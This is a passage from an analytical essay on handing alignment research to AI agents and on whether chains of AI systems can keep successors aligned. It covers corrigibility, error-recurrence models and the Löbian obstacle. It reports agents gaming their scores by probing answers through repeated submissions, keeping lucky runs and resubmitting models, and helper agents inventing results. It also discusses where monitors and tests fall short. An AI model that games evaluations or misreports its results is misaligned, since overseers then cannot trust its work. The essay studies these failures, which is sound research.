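For example, Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the work of reading images by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Doctors did not have to understand how the system reached each answer, because the trial compared outcomes.

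Sánchez also describes what can happen when nobody makes that comparison. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of cases. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not have noticed the overall pattern.

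The breast-screening trial worked because missed cancers were eventually detected and the AI system stayed the same. Developers who wrongly conclude that Agent N+1 is honest may get no similar evidence of their mistake. The research process also changes each time a new agent takes over, so it is no longer the process whose reliability they measured.

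## What AI-run alignment research has shown so far

When AIs do the research in an experiment, how much the experiment proves depends on how well people could check the work. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on this basis.

He calls the first kind "number-go-up", because people judge the work by whether one figure improves, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is of this kind, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users.

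Carlsmith puts most experiments on AI models in a category he calls normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what that interpretation predicts. No single number answers these questions, but further experiments and mathematical checks narrow down the answers, and scientists have a fairly good record of reaching agreement.

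People have to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, before they can test it, so they can only think and argue about it. Einstein's relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it. A safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

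So far, agents have had their clearest successes where people gave them a number to improve.

### Improving a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They were scored on the share of the performance gap recovered, a measure OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On that task, the 2023 experiments had typically recovered about 10% of the gap.

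Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because they only tuned existing methods. The agents also worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112.

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure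 of success.

Even so, the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could not see the right answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. If changing only one answer raised the score, the new answer was right. Agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained many copies of a model from different random starts and kept the one that happened to score highest.

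On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the weak teacher. This gives a good score but no evidence that a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model. Testing on harder problems did not expose such shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

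They then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The other recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse at coding, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer on code.

When researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. The researchers suspect their way of drawing out the model's own judgements was too simple. A single attempt can't establish whether the agents' methods work on large models, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee success on large ones.

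Even with better security, the design would still be limited because computing the score requires correct answers, which nobody would have if people were the weak supervisors of a system that knew more than they did. A method might work only because small models make a particular kind of mistake, and this experiment could not show whether it would also work with human supervisors.

### Fixing ten known faults

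In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider set of measures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

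Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the distance to perfect performance that the training covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

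The researchers protected the test better than in April. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each fault they kept one benchmark entirely secret from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over, so the result depended on people choosing a varied set of measures.

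For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it. For each of the seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For three faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. A researcher who could run the experiment would have noticed these problems.

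The agents also had more chances to get lucky, because their result for each fault is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise shifted each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

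In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the average of their proposals, which makes the difference look larger than it is between the best methods. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, people seem to contribute more by choosing good benchmarks than by suggesting how to do better on them.

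The experiment could not reveal faults that the benchmarks don't cover. Chen and colleagues point out that a fault may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark and could still be dangerous in a more capable model. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also tended to use the same techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, so a hidden weakness in that technique would affect nearly all of those methods.

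A monitor that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But the monitor could easily miss the same problems the agents miss, and it wasn't looking for honest mistakes in a method.

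The same paper describes something close to a real step in a chain of AIs building more capable AIs. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

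This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence of alignment than the main experiment. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas the main experiment used Petri as an independent test. Petri also covered only the ten faults, so two models with similar scores could still behave very differently in ways it didn't test.

### Answering an open question

Research often has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do this kind of research, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's main question and had six days to write its own paper. It had $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus money for computing. The original authors then graded the result as they would a conference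 submission.

One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. This is what Carlsmith calls normal science. An agent can run experiments, but it also has to decide which ones matter and when it has an answer.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the agent software. Their research was much worse. The researchers who ran the study gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

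The agent working on changed data tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In a safety assessment, the same mistake would be to conclude that a system does not scheme because six tests found no scheming.

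The other agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring the question but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied on small or artificial datasets and left more than half of their budgets for AI models unspent.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims, which left the papers honest but uninteresting. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

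This suggests that current models may be better at criticising research than at acting on the criticism. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish how accurate the AI reviews were.

They found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, but the lead agent caught all five. The papers failed because of poor judgement.

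People noticed the poor judgement because they had spent months on the same questions. Conference reviewers usually have a few hours. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Later in a chain, people may not have worked on the agent's question at all.

The study covers only two papers. Its reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the unjustified negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

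The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw most of the same problems. That agent found a more realistic dataset but used its whole budget in just over two days. They did not have access to Anthropic's strongest model, so these results may understate what agents can do.

Better agents would not necessarily make this test more reassuring, because it reveals only the mistakes that an expert notices when reading the paper. If a stronger agent wrote a convincing paper with a subtle error, the researchers might accept it and count it as a success.

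### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic tested models on the kind of decision that went wrong in those papers, such as when to give up on an idea, by comparing their proposed next steps with what a person had done. The best model's proposal won 64% of the time when the person had taken a detour, but models' proposals won only about 20% of the time when the person had chosen well.

Neither figure shows whether the model would choose better over a whole session, because that depends on how often people take detours. If a share $x$ of the moments are detours and both rates hold, the model wins half the time overall when

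$$0.64x + 0.20(1-x) = 0.5,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.68$. People would therefore have to go wrong at more than two thirds of such moments before the model made the better choice most of the time. With only 129 detours, the 64% also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the Claude judge had to predict their results. It may have rated ideas that resembled what eventually worked above different ideas that would have led to a better answer.

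The way Anthropic selected the detours also excludes the errors that matter most for a chain. Anthropic looked for sessions that went off course and later got back on track, so a session in which a researcher followed a wrong lead to a wrong conclusion and nobody noticed would not qualify. The rise from 51% to 64% since November 2025 is therefore evidence that models are getting better at avoiding detours people eventually recognise, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody recognises.

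### When there may be no second try

In all of these studies, mistakes did little harm. When the April method barely helped Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers could learn from the result and try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers will not always have that chance. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose the errors that reviewers miss, and researchers can correct them. But developers have to rely on indirect evidence when they decide whether to deploy a powerful system, and if they are too optimistic, the system could do serious harm before anyone finds the error.

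Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to be reliable at hard-to-supervise tasks the first time. Carlsmith sees this as a difference between capabilities and safety research. If a reward-hacking agent ruins a training run, the company loses some time and money and starts again, but it might not get that chance if the agent leaves a critical flaw in the case for a system's safety.

The argument is much stronger for systems that could cause irreversible harm than for a chatbot that developers can withdraw if it turns out to be more sycophantic than they thought. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can reliably test alignment methods on models weaker than people, where the risk is low. Developers run into difficulty when they rely on those tests for the more dangerous systems, which may behave differently in ways the weaker models could not show.

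### Using what can be checked to improve the checks

Carlsmith replies that developers don't have to automate every kind of research at once. They can start with experimental work, where results help them correct mistakes, and have agents do a huge amount of it. Much of that work can go into better ways of evaluating AI systems and their output, which developers can then use to judge the conceptual work that experiments cannot settle. He thinks this is no more circular than developers building an AI system that does physics without first doing a lot of physics themselves.

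He suggests some concrete experiments. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using different oversight methods. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. They could test a model's forecasting on events that happened after its training data ended.

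Researchers could study the model itself in a similar way. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, researchers can train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second. That gives some evidence of how well it would do on the third, provided the model isn't deliberately behaving differently when people can check its answers.

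The April study was an early attempt at this. Anthropic hoped that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. The study's method recovered 94% of the gap on maths but only 47% on coding, so it is still far from that goal. But the results do show that researchers can find this kind of difference when they have the answers for both tasks.

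Researchers cannot make the same comparison on work without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that research on how models generalise could help, but people would still have to judge whether the skill had carried over. If they misjudge this, more experiments on the checkable task won't necessarily correct the mistake.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case will always need some conceptual work, and that building safe superintelligence will probably need a lot. But he argues that reaching the first AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers may take little enough new conceptual work that people could do most of it themselves. He is "cautiously optimistic" about this but acknowledges that a purely conceptual advance may be necessary first.

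His plan also depends on experiments being fast. Researchers can inspect a model's behaviour and internal activity directly, and many experiments need little computing power, such as the half-hour training runs in the August study. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so it could advance faster even if alignment research keeps improving.

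A useful next experiment would be to give Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers a mix of sound papers and papers with known flaws. If the reviewers could tell them apart, developers would have reason to train agents to act on the criticism. If the reviewers also rejected the sound papers, their fifteen rounds of correct verdicts would be very weak evidence that they can judge a paper's quality.

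## Whether each AI can keep its successor on course

If AI systems learned to judge research well, developers could let each one build and check the next. The case for trusting the last system in such a chain has the form of mathematical induction:

1. The first system is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy system can build a slightly more capable one and check it well enough that the new system is trustworthy too.
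3. So every system in the chain is trustworthy, including the last.

If the first AI is trustworthy and every trustworthy AI builds a trustworthy successor, then every AI in the chain is trustworthy, however long the chain is. This argument works only if "trustworthy" means the same thing at every step. It fails if each AI only has to be almost as trustworthy as the one that built it, because small losses can add up until a later AI is no longer trustworthy.

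Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) defends a plan of this kind in detail. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says a developer has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. People may still approve each deployment at that point, but their approval is a formality if agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day.

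He calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use in every respect that matters for safety. Developers also need evidence that it is as skilled as the people it replaces. He asks only whether handing over is safer than keeping people in charge, since people also leak secrets and make mistakes. That may be the right question for a developer who has to choose. But agents could be no worse than people and still fail often, so meeting this standard would not show that the last system is trustworthy.

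### Whether people can start the chain

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the first premise in a comment on Clymer's post. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI whose alignment arguments they are right to trust. Suppose that in 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had trained an AI to point out mistakes in its forecasts about AI, and that the judges rating the AI's criticism always preferred reassuring criticism. The AI would have learned to reassure them. Other commenters thought this was unfair to Open Philanthropy, whose forecast covered a wide range of dates, but the argument applies to any judges with a shared bias.

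Clymer's first answer was a version of iterated amplification that starts with an AI imitating Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies together produce what he might produce in six months, a new AI learns to imitate that, and the cycle repeats until an AI can imitate decades of his work. One commenter objected that some work has to happen in sequence, so extra copies can't speed it up, and that Ought's experiments with divided work had gone badly. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had used it only as an illustration.

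Clymer expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers and then fine-tune them on tasks that are hard to check. The fine-tuning would teach agents how reasonable people change their minds rather than what people currently believe. Developers could show an agent new evidence and see whether it revises its view as a careful person would. If it did, and it wasn't faking, Clymer would expect a long period of its work to turn out about as well as a long period of human work.

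Sensible responses to individual pieces of evidence are a better target than people's current opinions, because a judge with a wrong conclusion may still recognise such a response. But small biases in each response can add up over many pieces of evidence, just as a mild preference in filtering training data does over many rounds, and a reviewer would be unlikely to object to any single response. For much of the evidence about alignment, people also disagree about how much a careful person should change their view.

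Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control a smarter group in turn, and so on up to 140, until the people with an IQ of 60 really ran the government. Clymer accepted the comparison if "controlling" was changed to "creating". He thought the people at the start could not restrain the systems at the end but could still be right to trust them.

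Another commenter pointed out that an agent can pass the tests honestly and still fail at the real job. For example, a kind musician who takes charge of a country's economy may make terrible decisions even though their kindness is real. Clymer replied that developers would have to demonstrate the agents' skill separately, and that agents could follow instructions instead of settling new moral questions.

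Another commenter thought developers would also need to show that an agent really tries on long, confusing tasks that are hard to check, and considered this achievable but not trivial. Clymer expects ordinary behavioural tests to be enough. For hard-to-supervise tasks, this is the weakest part of his case, because the people grading those tests have the same flawed judgement that made the tasks hard to supervise.

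### Small steps and a ball in a bowl

Developers can test the first agents only on work much simpler than what they will eventually do. Clymer proposes having the agents extend the tests as they go, so that no generation faces work far beyond what the previous one could test. He also raises the objection that some error might accumulate at every step, so that splitting the gap between tested and eventual work into smaller steps achieves nothing.

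He replies with an analogy. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push, and only a hard push sends it over the rim. If each new generation changes things slightly, agents may find and repair whatever has broken before the next change arrives. In the comments, he agreed that errors might compound if nobody watched for them, but argued that faithful agents would be watching. They could also create a varied population of successors that break in different ways and notice each other's faults. (How well this works depends on how correlated the errors are.)

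Clymer says he doesn't know whether the analogy holds in practice, but he argues that agents could investigate the question as well as people could. That supports his relative claim, but it doesn't make the analogy any more likely to hold.

### Why a flawed system might help to correct itself

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect that small errors would tend to be corrected from one AI to the next instead of growing. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and tries to ensure that its successors do the same.

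Most goal-directed agents would prefer successors that share their own goals. If training has given such an agent a slightly distorted version of what people want, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it is partly wrong about what those are, it can still know that the overseer would like its successors to understand them more accurately.

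Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its users like long reports. If its goal is to have long reports written, it will build a successor with the same goal. If its goal is to give users what they want, it will treat that belief as a guess and try to build a successor that notices complaints and writes shorter reports.

On this view, developers don't have to hit a narrow target. Christiano compares the usual picture of AI systems designing their successors to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own picture to walking along the bottom of a ravine. This also resolves the problem of the heap, because slight losses of corrigibility don't accumulate if a system only has to be corrigible enough to stay in the ravine. Developers can then concentrate on the larger failures that would take it out of the ravine.

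Christiano's argument covers an agent that accepts correction because its overseer wants it to. He thinks this is easy to learn, since a system needs only a crude model of people to predict that someone who presses an off switch wants the machine to turn off. The argument doesn't cover an agent that might accept correction only because it shares people's long-term values and sees correction as useful for achieving them. If that agent's values differ slightly from people's, it has a reason to resist.

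Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then reinterpret corrigibility in some extreme way once it is smarter. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons instead of being a rule it examines and reconsiders. He acknowledged that learned corrigibility can't protect a system from failures of learning itself, such as a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar situation, and described his account as simplified and "not at all formal".

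### Writing the disagreement as a recurrence

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $e_n$ be the size of the $n$th system's error on some scale, and suppose that

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b.$$

Here $a$ is the share of a system's error that its successor still has after all the building, checking and repairing, and $b$ is the new error that each step adds. If the chain starts with no error and $a$ is not exactly 1, the error after $n$ steps is

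$$e_n = b\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a}.$$

With $b = 1$, the results are as follows.

| Steps | $a = 0.8$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

If $a$ is 0.8, each system removes a fifth of the error it inherits, and the total levels off at $b/(1-a)$, which is 5. If $a$ is 1, every mistake survives unchanged. If $a$ is 1.2, old mistakes grow. Christiano's argument implies that $a$ is below 1 for corrigible systems, while an agent that faithfully copies its own goals has an $a$ of 1. This model allows later systems to undo earlier mistakes, unlike the model that multiplies each step's chance of success.

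An error that levels off can still be too large. If people can tolerate an error of 3, the chain with $a = 0.8$ passes that limit at the fifth step. The error added at each step, $b$, may also grow as the systems take on harder work. If it rises by 10% a step, the total error will eventually do the same, even with the same rate of correction.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that correction fails once the error is large enough. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 while the error is below 8 and 1.2 above that, because a badly flawed system is worse at correcting errors. If the error has settled at 5 and one unlucky step adds 2 extra points, it rises to 7, then falls to 6.6, then 6.3, and continues back toward 5. If the unlucky step adds 4 extra points instead, the error rises to 9, then 11.8, then 15.2. A long record of successful correction is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after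 a larger mistake.

### What it would take to measure the correction

Watching a single chain is a poor way to estimate $a$. After three steps, the errors in the table are 2.4, 3 and 3.6, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the differences between them.

An experiment could do better by planting errors. Researchers would make two versions of the same system, one with an error of 2 and one with an error of 6, and have each build a successor under the same conditions. If the successors had errors of 2.6 and 5.8, then

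$$a = \frac{5.8 - 2.6}{6 - 2} = 0.8,$$

and $b$ would be 1. The researchers would have to repeat this with several kinds of fault and at several levels of capability, because nothing guarantees that $a$ stays the same. They would also need a way to measure the errors that doesn't depend on the systems under test.

Existing experiments test only parts of whether each AI can keep its successor on course. When Roe and colleagues passed traits from model to model, restarting from the same original model each time, the traits mostly faded or held steady, but no model was trying to repair anything. Anthropic has used one Claude model to reduce known faults in a more capable one, but people chose the faults and supplied the measures.

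Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had tested his idea. His theory predicts a bowl for systems trained that way, so the experiment above would be a good first test.

### Errors that the system does not count as errors

A single value of $a$ doesn't account for whether anyone notices a fault. A system can help repair a fault that it recognises or that its overseer complains about, but nobody tries to repair a fault that both miss.

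Suppose Agent N summarises every disputed question as a single probability and never mentions that experts disagree. It thinks this is clear writing, and reviewers like it too. Agent N can teach Agent N+1 to do the same while cooperating fully, because it believes people want clear writing. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, would help only once somebody objected to the summaries.

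For faults like this, $a$ is about 1 at best. Suppose each step adds 0.9 points of error that somebody recognises, with $a = 0.8$, and 0.1 points that nobody recognises, with $a = 1.2$. After ten steps, the recognised error is 4.0 and the unrecognised error is 2.6. After twenty, they are 4.4 and 18.7. Developers who tracked only the faults they knew about would see the error level off and conclude that each AI was keeping its successor on course.

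A related limit is that a chain of models can preserve information about what people want, but can't supply information that people never gave. A commenter on Clymer's post described this limit after passing questions through a series of increasingly capable models. The later models kept asking about details that neither the user nor the earlier models had realised were missing. When the commenter let the earlier models answer, they either didn't know or guessed unreliably. The last model doesn't need the earlier ones if it can work out what people meant, and if it can't, weaker models are unlikely to know either.

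### When testing stops finding problems

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen accepts that developers and a cooperative AI could quickly fix the faults they can detect. He expects the process to stall after that, with the most important faults still unfixed.

His analogy is a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake has waves that large. The builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to calculate how strong each part must be. If they change the design only when a lake test goes wrong, the ship will do well on lakes but may still fail in the ocean.

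An AI system may change after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person may follow a habit because it pleased their parents, then drop it after examining it closely. A model could similarly defer to people out of habit until it has reason to examine that habit. If it had earlier reported no problem, the report would have been honest, because the problem did not exist yet. Gillen thinks the AI is mostly in the same position as its developers, since both have to guess how it will change.

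Developers might measure the recurrence's $a$ correctly on today's systems and find that it differs later. Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining many design flaws that would pass every available test, and he admits that this method can exaggerate the danger by turning up implausible flaws. His case for expecting hidden faults is much stronger than his case for near-certain failure. He also accepts that better tests would still improve the odds of success somewhat.

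It also matters how developers respond when a test finds a problem. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Clymer posted, asked what the plan was for a system caught scheming, since training against the test might only teach it to hide its scheming better. Such training could also conceal unintentional faults. Another commenter suggested using the test for validation instead, so that developers would discard the system, train a new one by a different method, and test again.

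Suppose half of all training methods produce a sound system, and the test passes every sound system and one in five unsound ones. A system that passes is then sound with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 83\%.$$

This stays true however many methods developers try, as long as they pick them at random. If they trained every unsound system until it passed, without repairing it, passing would be no evidence of soundness and the figure would be 50%. In practice, researchers learn from failed attempts and choose methods that are more likely to pass, so the real figure falls between the two. Validation is clearly the better use of a test, but its value still depends on how many unsound systems the test lets through.

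### Why a system cannot simply prove its successor sound

If a system could prove mathematically that its successor will act safely, that would avoid many of these problems. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", which build successors with the same important properties, like a tile pattern that repeats across a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's future actions and check each one, because if it could predict every action, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The entry on *Tiling Agents* on the forum LessWrong describes this trust as a proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

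For a statement $\varphi$, such as "this action is safe", the agent would need to prove

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}.$$

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out in most cases. If $T$ can prove this sentence about $\varphi$, then $T$ can already prove $\varphi$ itself. So the agent can vouch for a conclusion only if it could have reached that conclusion on its own, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. If it could vouch for every conclusion in advance, including false ones such as $0 = 1$, its axioms would be contradictory.

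The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. For example, it could start with $T_{10}$, which is strong enough to prove that everything $T_9$ proves is true. Its successor would use $T_9$, the next would use $T_8$, and the system using $T_0$ could not approve another successor in this way. Each system would be smarter in other respects but able to prove less than the one before it.

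*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests two solutions. The first is to let the successor think but not act, so that the first agent judges each conclusion as it arrives instead of approving them all in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from changes. The second solution lets the successor act, but replaces proof with a less demanding standard called assertibility.

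The obstacle also affects more ordinary models of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study the general problem of reasoning reliably about a smarter future version of oneself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't write convincingly about characters much smarter than themselves.

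### What changes for systems that reason with probabilities

The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that a chain of learned systems must fail, because language models act without a proof and developers deploy them based on tests. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents could trust their successors, but the paper sketches some first results on that question.

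Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation before anything happens. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another plan that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on behaviour, both plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the one with the rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

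A more realistic theorem covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and doesn't know exactly what it will do later, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each change the agent makes to itself can affect its response to only one situation. The agent also has to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Demski and colleagues write that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can provide significant practical advice.

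Even a perfect theorem of this kind would solve only part of the problem for a chain, because an agent that sees no reason to change its successor also preserves existing faults. In the recurrence, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the chain keeps whatever error it started with and adds none. Christiano's argument would give an $a$ below 1, but he has no theorem for it.

One part of the formal work does apply to learned systems. A weaker system can't foresee everything a stronger one will do, so it has to rely on general evidence about how the stronger one reasons. If it looks for reasoning like its own, it can again miss the mistakes they share.

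Proof would also matter more if systems changed themselves very often. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion independent changes, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish. Developers describe plans with far fewer steps, so weaker evidence can be enough, although it still has to be about the right thing.

### The case for and against handing the research over

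Carlsmith develops Leike's case for using AI to do alignment research. If people can work out how to build an aligned superintelligence directly, they can also build an aligned system that is only as good as the best human researchers, since that is no harder. So they can use AI to do alignment research whenever the direct approach is possible, and perhaps even when it isn't. People already expect AI to help with capabilities in this way, and hardly anyone imagines that humans will design a superintelligence without help from earlier AI systems.

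Carlsmith also expects that any AI system capable of taking control from people would be capable of top-level alignment research. It would probably need that research to keep its own successors loyal to its goals. So for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would have systems that could do this research, and the difficulty would be getting them to do it safely. Clymer adds that agents working ten times as fast as people could fit about five years of research into six months. They would also be working on the very systems they have to align, while people today have to guess what those systems will be like.

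This is a good argument that the indirect route is easier to build, but it is less convincing about whether developers would know they had succeeded. Whether they build a superintelligence or an AI that does research, they need some way to find out if it is flawed, and a flawed research AI may wrongly tell them that nothing is wrong.

Critics of the plan also have an argument that doesn't depend on finding a particular flaw. Developers who intend to leave alignment to AI are admitting that they don't expect to solve it themselves. They don't know how hard the problem is, and they propose to solve it with a method that nobody has used on anything comparable. People tend to underestimate how hard unfamiliar problems are and overestimate how well untried methods will work, and if this plan fails, there may be no chance to try again.

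The usual reply is that a rival would otherwise build the same systems with even less care. That may justify following the plan in a race, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to work. It is also a reason to look for ways to slow the race, which Carlsmith also considers very important. He accepts that research at the level of the best human experts may not be enough, however much of it is done. In that case, he sees two options: never build superintelligence, or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. Even then, he thinks automated research could help by producing evidence of the danger.

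Developers can hand work over to AI in stages. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes trusting AI fully on some tasks while controlling it on others, and predicts that this will matter well before anyone defers completely. For instance, a company could let agents choose and run experiments but have people decide whether to deploy the next system. People could then stop the chain at any step, but they would have no reason to do so over errors that neither they nor the agents recognise.

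## How reliable the last system can be shown to be

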